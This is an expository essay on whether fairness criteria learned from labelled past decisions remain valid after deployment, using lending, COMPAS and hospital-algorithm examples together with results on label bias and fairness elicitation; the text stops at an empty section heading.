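# Whether fairness criteria learned from labelled examples remain valid after deployment

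## Learning a standard of fairness from past decisions

Many banks, employers, courts and public agencies now use machine-learning systems to help make decisions about large numbers of people. These programs derive a decision rule from records of earlier cases. Each record pairs a description of a person with a label, the answer for that case, such as "repaid", "hired" or "broke the rule". Deployment means applying the rule to new people whose answers nobody knows yet.

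A rule of this kind can be accurate and still treat people unfairly, so researchers and regulators also want a fairness criterion, a condition that decisions must meet to count as fair. Very often the criterion is learned from the same labelled past decisions as the rule. The system then applies it to different people, at a later time and in circumstances that have changed, perhaps partly because of the system itself, so each deployment raises the question of whether the criterion is still correct.

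In the standard textbook on the subject, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) call it a "leap of faith" to assume that unknown outcomes in people's lives will follow recorded patterns. Institutions made this assumption for centuries before computers, and insurers were among the first. Anyone who uses a learned fairness criterion makes it twice, once in predicting outcomes and again in judging those predictions by a standard learned from past decisions.

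### From loan files to decisions

A lender might have ten years of loan files. Each file holds a past borrower's features, such as income, debts and payment history (together, X), and a label Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The system learns to predict repayment, which is called its target. A learning algorithm searches for a function of the features, r(X), that comes as close as possible to the labels. Least squares, one old method, picks the function with the smallest sum of squared differences between r(X) and Y.

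The result is a score that ideally equals P(Y = 1 | X), the share of people with exactly those features who repay, so a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten of them repay. *Classification*, the textbook's technical chapter, compares this ideal score to a lookup table with one row for every combination of features. The number of rows grows exponentially with the number of features, so no lender has enough files to fill the table, and the algorithm has to estimate the missing rows by generalising from the ones it has.

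To turn scores into decisions, the lender picks a threshold t and approves every applicant with r(X) > t. If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost the same, the best threshold is one half. If a default costs the lender three times what a repaid loan earns, the best threshold is three quarters, because at that score the expected gain (0.75 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 3). The ratio of losses to earnings comes from the lender's accounts, since the labels don't contain it.

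Suppose the lender now worries about discrimination between two groups of applicants. Deleting the group from the files mostly fails to prevent it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point to "redundant encodings", meaning that the remaining features together usually reveal the group, even when each is only weakly related to it. Someone therefore has to define fair treatment of the groups and check for it.

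### Three ways labels supply a criterion

The lender's old files can contribute to that standard in quite different ways, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The system may be trained to imitate loan officers' past decisions, with "approved" as the label. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the textbook, describes this as automation that replicates informal human judgment, and gives the example of software trained to grade essays as human graders did. Nobody writes down a fairness criterion. If the officers had one, it enters the system along with everything else that influenced their decisions.

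Alternatively, a person can write the criterion as a formula and use the labels only as inputs to it. The label is then "repaid", which records what the borrower did rather than what a loan officer thought. Hardt and colleagues call such formulas "oblivious" because checking them requires only the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome. With a yes-or-no decision, two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, that distribution consists of eight numbers, and an auditor who has them can check whether the lender meets the criterion without seeing the inside of its system.

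In the remaining case, the system learns the criterion itself. The lender, or a regulator, shows people pairs of applicants and asks whether the two deserve the same treatment. People label each pair "alike" or "not alike", and an algorithm fits a general standard to their answers. Inferring the standard people apply by asking them structured questions is called elicitation.

### The main criteria, on one table

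Write Ŷ = 1 for an approved application and G for the applicant's group, A or B. Four criteria compare the groups.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among those who would repay, in other words equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for those who would default, so that the false positive rates match as well:

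P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

Predictive parity turns the condition around. Among those approved, the share who repay (the positive predictive value, PPV) must be equal:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

For this lender, "positive" refers to the good outcome, repayment, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. In work on criminal justice, "positive" usually refers to reoffending, so a false positive is someone wrongly predicted to reoffend.

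Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and we know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender can know.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would repay, and approved | 640 | 400 |
| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| Would default, and approved | 40 | 100 |
| All approved | 680 | 500 |
| Approval rate | 68% | 50% |
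| True positive rate | 640/800 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 40/200 = 20% | 100/500 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 640/680 = 94% | 400/500 = 80% |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly, but it violates demographic parity by 18 percentage points and predictive parity by 14. Whether it is fair therefore depends on which criterion in the table one applies.

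Each criterion has arguments in its favour. Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity by arguing that people who repay their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one. They reject demographic parity because a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. They also object that it rules out a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who repay, when repayment rates differ between groups. Defenders of demographic parity can answer that all groups have an equal claim to credit and that the outcome label is the wrong measure of merit. Demographic parity is the only one of the four criteria that does not use that label.

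Individual fairness leaves groups aside. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar treatment. They assume a metric d(x, y), a number for how different two applicants are with respect to the task, and a decision procedure M that assigns each applicant a probability for each outcome. The procedure is fair if, for every pair of people,

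D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a plain yes or no, one standard choice of D is just the difference between the two chances of approval. If two applicants lie 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of a loan, the other's chance must fall between 60 and 80 percent. The lender's sharp threshold fails this test at once: applicants scoring 0.749 and 0.751 are nearly the same person to any sensible metric, and one gets a certain refusal and the other a certain approval. That is why Dwork and colleagues work with randomised decisions.

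Individual fairness depends on the similarity metric d, which the formula does not specify. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that for a large population even writing the metric down may be infeasible. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) also discusses what it means for people to be similar, and mentions Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter. The need to infer a criterion from people's judgments is therefore greatest for individual fairness.

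### Why the group criteria conflict

Satisfying all four group criteria at once is mathematically impossible whenever the groups differ in their base rate, the share p of people whose outcome is positive (80 percent in group A, 50 percent in group B).

The reason takes a few lines. In a group of N people, the approved who repay number TPR × p × N, where TPR is the true positive rate, and the approved who default number FPR × (1 − p) × N, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among the approved is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of predictive value. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and rearranging gives the identity in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

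FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova writes the true positive rate (TPR) as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different p, their false positive rates must differ. A lender that approves at least one applicant who repays can avoid this only by making no false approvals.

Suppose the lender in the table wants to raise group B's predictive value to group A's 94 percent while still approving 80 percent of B's repayers. It must then approve only 25 of B's future defaulters instead of 100, which lowers B's false positive rate to 5 percent, while A's is 20 percent. This achieves predictive parity but violates equalized odds. Keeping B's false positive rate at 20 percent would require a true positive rate of 320 percent, which is impossible. Demographic parity would require approving 680 people in B. Since only 500 would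 repay, at least 180 of those loans would go to people who default, and the predictive value would be at most 74 percent, below the 94 percent that predictive parity requires.

The conflict became public through COMPAS, a score of the risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had been scored as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true. A score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates when base rates differ, and in this data 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended.

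The same problem arises when a system produces scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that a score can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The first, calibration within groups, means that of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70 percent have positive outcomes. The other two are balance conditions, which require that people with positive outcomes have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people with negative outcomes.

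The lender's numbers are enough to see why. Let x be the average score of repayers and y that of defaulters, the same in both groups as balance requires. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

and the only solution is x = 1, y = 0, a score that is never wrong. Nor does a little tolerance help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score which nearly meets the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, take up the same tension between calibration within groups and equalized odds by relaxing both.

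*Classification* compares several lending policies using 2003 Federal Reserve data on 174,047 people with credit scores, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. The policies use the same score and differ only in their thresholds. A single threshold for everyone earns more than equalized odds, which earns more than demographic parity. Under demographic parity, the false positive rate among Black borrowers is over three times the rate among Asian borrowers.

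An algorithm that simply fits the labels well tends, by default, to produce scores that are roughly calibrated within each group, provided the group can be inferred from the features. *Classification* illustrates this with a standard model that predicts income from US census survey data for California, Texas and Florida. The model had no fairness constraint, yet its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A lender that fits a model to repayment labels without considering fairness will therefore tend to come close to calibration and, if base rates differ between groups, will probably not satisfy equalized odds.

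### Three meanings of "remains valid"

The claim that a criterion remains valid after deployment could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

In the simplest sense, a fairness criterion remains valid if the measured equality still holds. The lender approved 80 percent of repayers in each group among its old borrowers. With the right records, we can check whether it still does so among this year's applicants by counting.

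A different claim is that the measure still captures what it was meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, which can't be observed directly, such as creditworthiness, and its operationalization, the observable quantity used in its place. The operationalization can fail to match the construct even when every calculation is correct. One of the paper's examples is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which measured monthly income over a rolling one-month window. A claimant who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result, even though the payments were added correctly.

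The speaker may instead mean that the standard is still the right one. Even if equal opportunity holds exactly and "repaid" measures what it should, a critic can object that equal treatment of those who would repay is too little to ask where one group's lower repayment rate reflects earlier exclusion from credit. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, one with several and sometimes incompatible theoretical understandings. A dispute over which understanding to adopt is about values, whereas a dispute over how best to measure an agreed one is about the assumptions behind the measurement. They want people to argue disputes about values openly as such, where those affected can follow them, instead of hiding them in the mathematics. Dwork and colleagues' earlier framework leaves room for this, since they expect the similarity metric to be, at best, society's current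 approximation, public and open to "continual refinement".

In practice, one of these meanings can easily apply when another does not. The lender might report true positive rates of 80 percent for both groups for a decade, but halfway through start counting loans as "repaid" when borrowers cleared them by taking out a second loan elsewhere. The rates would still be equal, but they would no longer measure what they used to. An auditor who looked only at the two rates would not notice the change.

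### The argument for lasting validity

If someone takes a standard from past cases, confirms on those cases that the system meets it, and then deploys the system with no further check, they are relying on an argument that they usually leave unstated. Stated in full, the argument has five premises.

1. The labels record what people judged fair. When an officer entered "approved", or a panel member marked two applicants "alike", the entry expressed a judgment about fair treatment. Where the criterion is a formula, the premise takes a slightly different form: the outcome label records the thing that, in people's judgment, gives an applicant a claim to the loan.

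2. The examples identify the criterion. Many different standards could fit the same finite set of cases. Either the cases single out the right one, or all the standards that fit them agree about the cases still to come.

3. The population stays alike. New applicants resemble past borrowers in their features, in the base rates of their groups and in the way features relate to labels.

4. Using the system does not change outcomes, records or people in any way that matters to the criterion. This excludes, among other things, performativity, the tendency of a prediction, once used, to change what it predicts.

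5. The standard of fairness stays the same. There is no normative drift, which is a change in what counts as fair as distinct from a change in the facts.

From these it follows that a criterion which was correct for the labelled cases is correct for the new ones too.

The measured equality depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, the link between the measure and what people meant by it on premises 1 and 2, and the standard itself on premise 5. Premise 4 also matters beyond the measured equality, because a system in use can change how outcomes are recorded. How much a lender relies on premise 2 depends on how the labels supply the criterion. It relies on that premise heavily if it imitates its old loan officers or fits a similarity metric to a panel's answers, but only a little if it writes down equal opportunity, because it has then chosen the formula itself.

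If a premise is false, the lender's standard might still suit its new applicants by luck. But the old loan files would no longer be a sufficient reason to think so, and the lender would need evidence from another source.

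## Whether labels record what people judged fair

A label is a short entry in a file, so very different acts can produce the same one. The plausibility of premise 1, that labels record what people judged fair, therefore depends on the label's content.

### What a label can state

Some labels record a fact, as when someone labels a dog in a photograph "large". Others record an outcome, such as "arrested again within two years", or a past decision, such as "hired". Still others record an explicit judgment that a rule was broken, such as "this outfit violates the dress code".

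Only the dress-code label directly records a person applying a standard to a case. "Hired" reflects the manager's judgment, but also the number of vacancies, the other candidates that week and any prejudices the manager had. "Arrested again" and "large" contain no judgment about fairness. Somebody else made that judgment by deciding that re-arrest should count against a defendant or that large dogs should be kept out.

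Outcome labels also often stand in for an outcome nobody observed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses COMPAS, the reoffending score, as its example. A court wants to know whether a defendant would reoffend if released, but the data records whether the police arrested the defendant again within two years of the score. There is usually no outcome to record for people who stay in jail or whom a bank turns down. Labels on text typically combine several people's answers by majority vote, so the label "abusive" may hide that two readers in five disagreed.

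### Judging facts and judging violations

One way to detect rule violations is to train a system to recognise whatever the rule prohibits. If a building bans large dogs, the system learns to recognise large dogs, and a line of code labels each one a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method gives the same answers as asking people directly if the rule was broken.

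They invented four rules, each of which forbade anything with at least one of three features:

- The dress code ruled out high skin exposure, clothes with text or images, and short shorts or skirts.
- The school meal policy ruled out high sugar content, a lot of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- The apartment building's pet code ruled out dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive in appearance.
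- The forum guidelines ruled out obscene comments, threats, and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion.

For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. In each condition, 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each one. In the factual condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present without ever seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a worker ticked at least one feature. In the normative condition, workers read the rule, said whether the photograph or comment broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Nobody worked in both conditions for the same rule.

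The two procedures should agree, because the rule depends only on the features. But in all four settings, the factual labels produced more violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was much larger for some objects than for others. The two conditions gave significantly different labels to 3.5 percent of the comments and 37.8 percent of the meals. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, the figure was 63 percent.

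To test whether the gap arose only because workers who saw the rule knew more about the situation, the researchers told another group about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, but still asked only about features. A significant gap remained. It also made little difference whether workers gave their verdict before or after listing the features, or whether the question was about violating the rule or complying with it.

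Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. The lender's threshold from earlier illustrates this. Suppose a worker is 60 percent sure that a dog is large and thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation. The worker will answer "yes" when asked whether the dog is large, but "no violation" when asked to judge a violation, because the threshold for an accusation is 75 percent. This explanation would account for the direction of the gap, but the experiment did not test it.

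The difference between the labels also affected the models trained on them. The researchers trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against normative labels for new objects. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted a violation where people had not judged there to be one. On average, switching from normative to factual labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For the forum comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1 percent, while training the small one on normative labels improved it by 5.5 percent, though results in that setting varied a good deal between runs.

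These gaps may not be the same size in other cases. All the workers came from one platform and lived in the United States or Canada, and the researchers deliberately picked objects that arguably had a forbidden feature, so close calls were probably more common than in ordinary life. One could also argue that the factual labels are better because they apply the rule consistently, and Balagopalan and colleagues leave that question open. But premise 1 is about what people judged, and a criterion built from factual labels is harsher than the standard people apply when they know they are judging.

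An employer that distrusts its managers' old judgments might accept the harsher standard to avoid their prejudices, but a measured quantity can also put a group at a disadvantage.

### Health cost as a label for health need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra attention, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the cost of their care the following year, which served as the label for need.

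The researchers could find the error because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They first compared the scores with costs, the label the algorithm had been built to predict, and the scores were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147 and White patients' averaged $4,995.

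Obermeyer and colleagues then compared scores with illness. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney tests showed the same pattern. This happened because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, $1,801 less per year for the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore had to underestimate Black patients' needs. Possible reasons for the spending gap include transport, jobs and child care, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients.

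To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Doctors who reviewed the scores before enrolment corrected little of the disparity. The patients they enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

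The researchers then trained three new models in the same way and on the same kind of data, but with a different label for each. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
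| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three labels was defensible, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they changed only the label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent to 7,758.

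*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label, since cost is well measured and reliably predicts the use of care. That is true if the check treats all patients as one population. Comparing cost with illness separately for each race would have caught the problem, and this is essentially what the researchers did, but it requires a measure of illness that doesn't come from the bills. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returned to the case with a race-balanced sample of only 1,024 patients, and reports that its method could pick out the least biased label from the same three outcomes. That method also requires the alternative outcomes to have been recorded.

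### Label bias as a flipped label

Researchers usually describe such errors by imagining two labels for each person. The true label Y is the one the file ought to contain, and the recorded label Ỹ is the one it does contain. In a group g, some share of the people whose true label is positive have a negative one on file:

v(g) = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1, G = g)

A similar rate describes errors in the other direction. Two groups therefore have four rates, which fully define how the true labels turn into the recorded ones (*ProbLog4Fairness*, 2025). The errors are ordinary noise if the rates are the same in both groups, and label bias if they differ. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) stresses that this difference matters in practice, because models tolerate a fair amount of random noise but are affected by even modest systematic errors.

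Suppose a bank's loan officers marked every applicant as a good or bad risk. The true label is whether the applicant would repay. The officers marked everyone in group A correctly, but in group B they marked half of those who would repay as bad risks, so v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 0.5. Suppose also that the files are detailed enough for a classifier to reproduce every mark.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
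| Applicants | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (true label) | 1,500 | 500 |
| Marked a good risk (recorded label) | 1,500 | 250 |
| Approved by the classifier | 1,500 | 250 |
| True positive rate by recorded labels | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate by recorded labels | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate by true labels | 100% | 50% |

This classifier matches the recorded labels perfectly, so it satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, and no audit that uses those labels will find a fault in it. Yet it rejects half of the people in group B who would have repaid. The only visible sign of the problem is the difference in approval rates, which are 50 percent in one group and 25 percent in the other. Demographic parity compares these rates, so its defenders have a point here, although unequal approval rates can also have an innocent explanation.

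Real files don't allow such perfect copying. If the officers' errors fell at random among the repayers in group B, the best score a model can learn for an applicant with features X is

P(Ỹ = 1 | X, B) = (1 − v) × P(Y = 1 | X, B)

where v is the flip rate in group B. A lender that approves everyone scoring above one half is then asking more of group B than it realises. An applicant from B needs a true chance of repaying above 1/(2(1 − v)). If the officers overlooked 30 percent of B's repayers, that comes to 71 percent, while applicants from A still need only 50. If they overlooked half, it comes to 100 percent and the lender approves nobody in group B.

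Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the effect of label bias in seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, left the test data alone, and recorded the gap in true positive rates between groups. In census data on income, flipping a fifth of the high-earning women's labels widened the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 points. Removing all the women from the training data also widened it to 21 points. For chest X-rays, flipping a fifth of these positive labels raised the gap from 1 point to 9, and flipping all of them raised it to 48. In the COMPAS data and in census data on employment, however, even flipping all of these labels made no significant difference.

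Ceccon and colleagues traced the difference between these datasets to how well the other features reveal a person's group. Biased labels did the most damage where a model could guess the group almost perfectly. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives the same dependence for applications from men and women. The bias a model inherits from its labels equals the average advantage the labels give to men, multiplied by the gap between male-presenting and female-presenting applications in how strongly the model's inputs indicate a male applicant. The inherited bias is therefore zero if the inputs carry no trace of gender.

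The experiments with flipped labels treat each dataset's original labels as true, so for COMPAS the "correct" answer is still re-arrest. They can therefore measure the damage done by added bias, but not how much bias the original labels already contained.

### Recovering the right classifier from biased labels

In 2019 two groups of researchers argued that an algorithm can still learn a good classifier from biased labels if it is given a fairness constraint. Under such a constraint, the algorithm chooses the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy a given fairness criterion. If the labels are wrong, accuracy measured against them is wrong too, and the constraint may lead the algorithm to a classifier that better matches the correct labels. Most people had seen these constraints as sacrificing accuracy for fairness.

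Blum and Stangl (2019) proved a result of this kind in *Recovering from Biased Data*, and the bank example can illustrate it. Suppose now that the features show only whether an application is strong or weak, and that half of the applications in each group are strong. Suppose also that in both groups, 90 percent of strong applicants and 10 percent of weak ones would repay. The officers again overlook half of B's repayers at random. The best policy is to approve the strong applicants in both groups.

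Among the 500 strong applicants in group B, 450 would repay, but the records show only 225 good risks and 275 bad ones. An algorithm that minimises errors on the records will therefore reject all 500. Measured against the records, approving the strong applicants in A and nobody in B produces 550 errors, while the best policy, which approves the strong applicants in both groups, produces 600.

Adding an equal opportunity constraint, measured on the same faulty records, rules out approving nobody in B, because the true positive rate would be zero there and 90 percent in A. The best policy satisfies the constraint because it approves 225 of the 250 recorded good risks in B, which is 90 percent, the same as in A. Random flips remove strong and weak repayers in equal proportion, so they leave the true positive rate unchanged. Rejecting everyone in both groups would also satisfy the constraint,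 but group A is large and correctly labelled, so this would produce 1,750 errors, and the algorithm selects the best policy instead.

Blum and Stangl show that this works for any flip rate below 100 percent, provided that group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time. But equalized odds fails, because the best policy approves 275 people in B who are recorded as bad risks, so its false positive rate appears to be 37 percent in B and 10 percent in A. Demographic parity fails when some of B's positive examples are missing from the records altogether. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting labels, warns that label noise can leave some fairness-aware algorithms more biased than ordinary ones.

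Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They created data with known true labels, added bias, and trained classifiers on the biased version. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate when scored against the biased labels, as earlier studies had found, but they were more accurate than an ordinary classifier when scored against the true labels. This advantage grew as the labels got worse. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' selection rates, a form of demographic parity.

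Later work has extended and narrowed these results. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the theorem to arbitrary data distributions, provided the most accurate classifier is fair and robust. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a bank with biased repayment labels and compared several remedies. When the bias lay in how the bank measured repayment, only two remedies helped: adjusting the finished decisions to meet demographic parity, and leaving the group out of the model. Leaving the group out can help only where the other features reveal little about it.

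### Why the labels cannot confirm the assumptions

Blum and Stangl assume that the two groups have equal base rates, that the best classifier is equally accurate for both, and that the flips are random within group B. Wick and colleagues assume that the true label is statistically independent of the group, which is known as the "we're all equal" assumption. To rely on either result, a bank would need to know whether the assumptions behind it hold for its own applicants, and it can't learn this from the records.

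In the bank's files, 45 percent of the strong applicants in group B and 5 percent of the weak ones are marked "good risk". One explanation, described above, is that 90 percent of the strong applicants and 10 percent of the weak ones would repay, but the officers overlooked half of them. Another is that the officers made no mistakes and only 45 and 5 percent would repay. Both explanations predict the same files, as do countless others in between. More data would make the 45 and 5 percent figures more precise, but would not show which explanation is correct.

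The right decision is different in each case. If the officers overlooked half the repayers, equal opportunity corrects an injustice. If the officers were right, the same constraint makes the bank approve 500 strong applicants in group B, of whom 275 default, which hurts the bank and probably the borrowers too. Wick and colleagues found something similar in COMPAS data where the groups' base rates really did differ. The fairness constraint at first lowered the classifier's accuracy on the true labels, and raised it only after they had added a lot of label bias. They leave practitioners to decide whether the assumption suits their case.

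The same difficulty limits any attempt to detect label bias from the data alone. Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure that compares how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, and it changed in response to the bias they injected. But the bank would get the same value under both explanations, because the measure is calculated from the same files, so a high value is only a reason to investigate. Blum and Stangl also describe a simpler repair, which in this example means counting each recorded good risk in group B three times. They calculate the flip rate for this repair by comparing the share of positives in the two groups, which requires assuming that the base rates are equal.

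Whether the errors are random is just as hard to verify. Suppose the officers overlooked 250 repayers in B as before, but these included all 50 who had weak applications. Every repayer still recorded in B is then a strong applicant, so the best policy has a recorded true positive rate of 100 percent in B and 90 percent in A. On these records it violates equal opportunity, so the constraint rules it out. The errors in health costs are probably not random either, because the patients whose bills understate their needs are likely to be those with the worst access to care.

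The missing information has to come from outside the labels. Blum and Stangl support equal base rates by citing evidence that groups commit some crimes at similar rates but police arrest them at very different rates. *ProbLog4Fairness* proposes setting the flip rates from knowledge of the field or from a small subset of cases that have both the biased and the unbiased label. The bank could build such a subset by asking a new panel to reassess a few hundred old applications. It would then be relying on the panel's labels to record what people judge fair, but people may label differently when they know that an AI will learn from their answers.

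## Whether examples are enough to identify the criterion

Even if the lender's panel answers every question sincerely, Premise 2 can still fail if the answers fit several standards that disagree about new applicants. Whether this happens depends on which questions the lender asks and how an algorithm turns the answers into a standard.

### Asking who resembles whom

Individual fairness needs a similarity metric that few people could write down. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes inferring it from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise who resembles whom without being able to state the rule.

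The arbiter answers two types of question. A triplet question asks whether applicant a is more like b or more like c. A distance question asks how different two applicants are, as a number between 0 and 1. People find it hard to give such numbers consistently, so the method uses as few distance questions as possible.

The algorithm picks one applicant, r, as a reference person and uses triplet questions to line up all the others by how much they differ from r. For 1,000 applicants this takes roughly 10,000 comparisons. It then asks for the distances of the first and last person in the line. If these differ by more than a chosen tolerance, it cuts the line in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise it gives everyone in that stretch the same distance. The estimate for any two applicants x and y is the difference between their distances from r:

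D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|

Going from r to y by way of x can't be shorter than going directly, so this estimate never exceeds the true distance, apart from the tolerance. An underestimate is safe because it only makes individual fairness stricter. But the estimate can be much too low. If x and y both lie 0.3 from r, the estimate is zero, while the true distance could be anything from 0 to 0.6. The lender would then have to give two people the same chance of a loan even if the arbiter considers them very different. To reduce this error, Ilvento uses several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

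To cover applicants the arbiter never saw, the method trains classifiers to predict whether a person lies within certain distances of each reference person. Ilvento proves that if such classifiers can be learned, the resulting metric will rarely exceed the arbiter's by more than a small margin on new pairs drawn from the same distribution as the training sample. The proof also assumes that all arbiters agree and that none changes her mind during the questioning, although a relaxed version lets them answer "too close to call". Ilvento reports no experiment with people. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) also learns a metric from triplet questions, but allows for error by treating each answer as partly random. Under its Bradley-Terry model, answers are nearly random when the two distances being compared are almost equal, and almost certain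 when they clearly differ.

### Turning comparisons into constraints

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, do without a metric. They show a stakeholder two people, A and B, and offer four answers: treat them the same, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. "A at least as well as B" becomes an inequality that the classifier has to satisfy:

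P(approve B) − P(approve A) ≤ γ

γ is a small allowance. An answer of "the same" becomes two such inequalities, one in each direction. A second allowance, η, limits the average violation beyond γ across all pairs in the questionnaire, with more weight on constraints that more stakeholders want. The stakeholders don't have to agree with one another, and their answers don't have to fit any metric.

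The algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier within these limits by simulating a repeated game between two players. One player chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of errors and penalties, and the other raises the penalties on the constraints that classifier violates. Averaging the chosen classifiers over many rounds gives a randomised rule close to the most accurate one available.

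Many rules can satisfy the same constraints, and the algorithm chooses among them by how accurately they predict the repayment labels. The labels therefore determine anything the panel left unspecified. If those labels are biased, this choice reintroduces the bias, even if the panel was fair-minded.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said whether the two should be treated equally. They were shown the defendants' age, sex, race and criminal record, but not whether they had reoffended. The answers produced 1,432 constraints. For some students, the algorithm could remove most of the unfairness with little loss of accuracy, but for others it did hardly better than mixing its best model with random guesses. Even among students who had set about 16 constraints each, the resulting error rates spanned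 nearly 8 percentage points. The students had no stake in the decisions, and the researchers measured the results on the same data they had used for training. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm runs on real answers, but not that the fitted rule matches a student's opinion of a new pair.

### Choosing between classifiers

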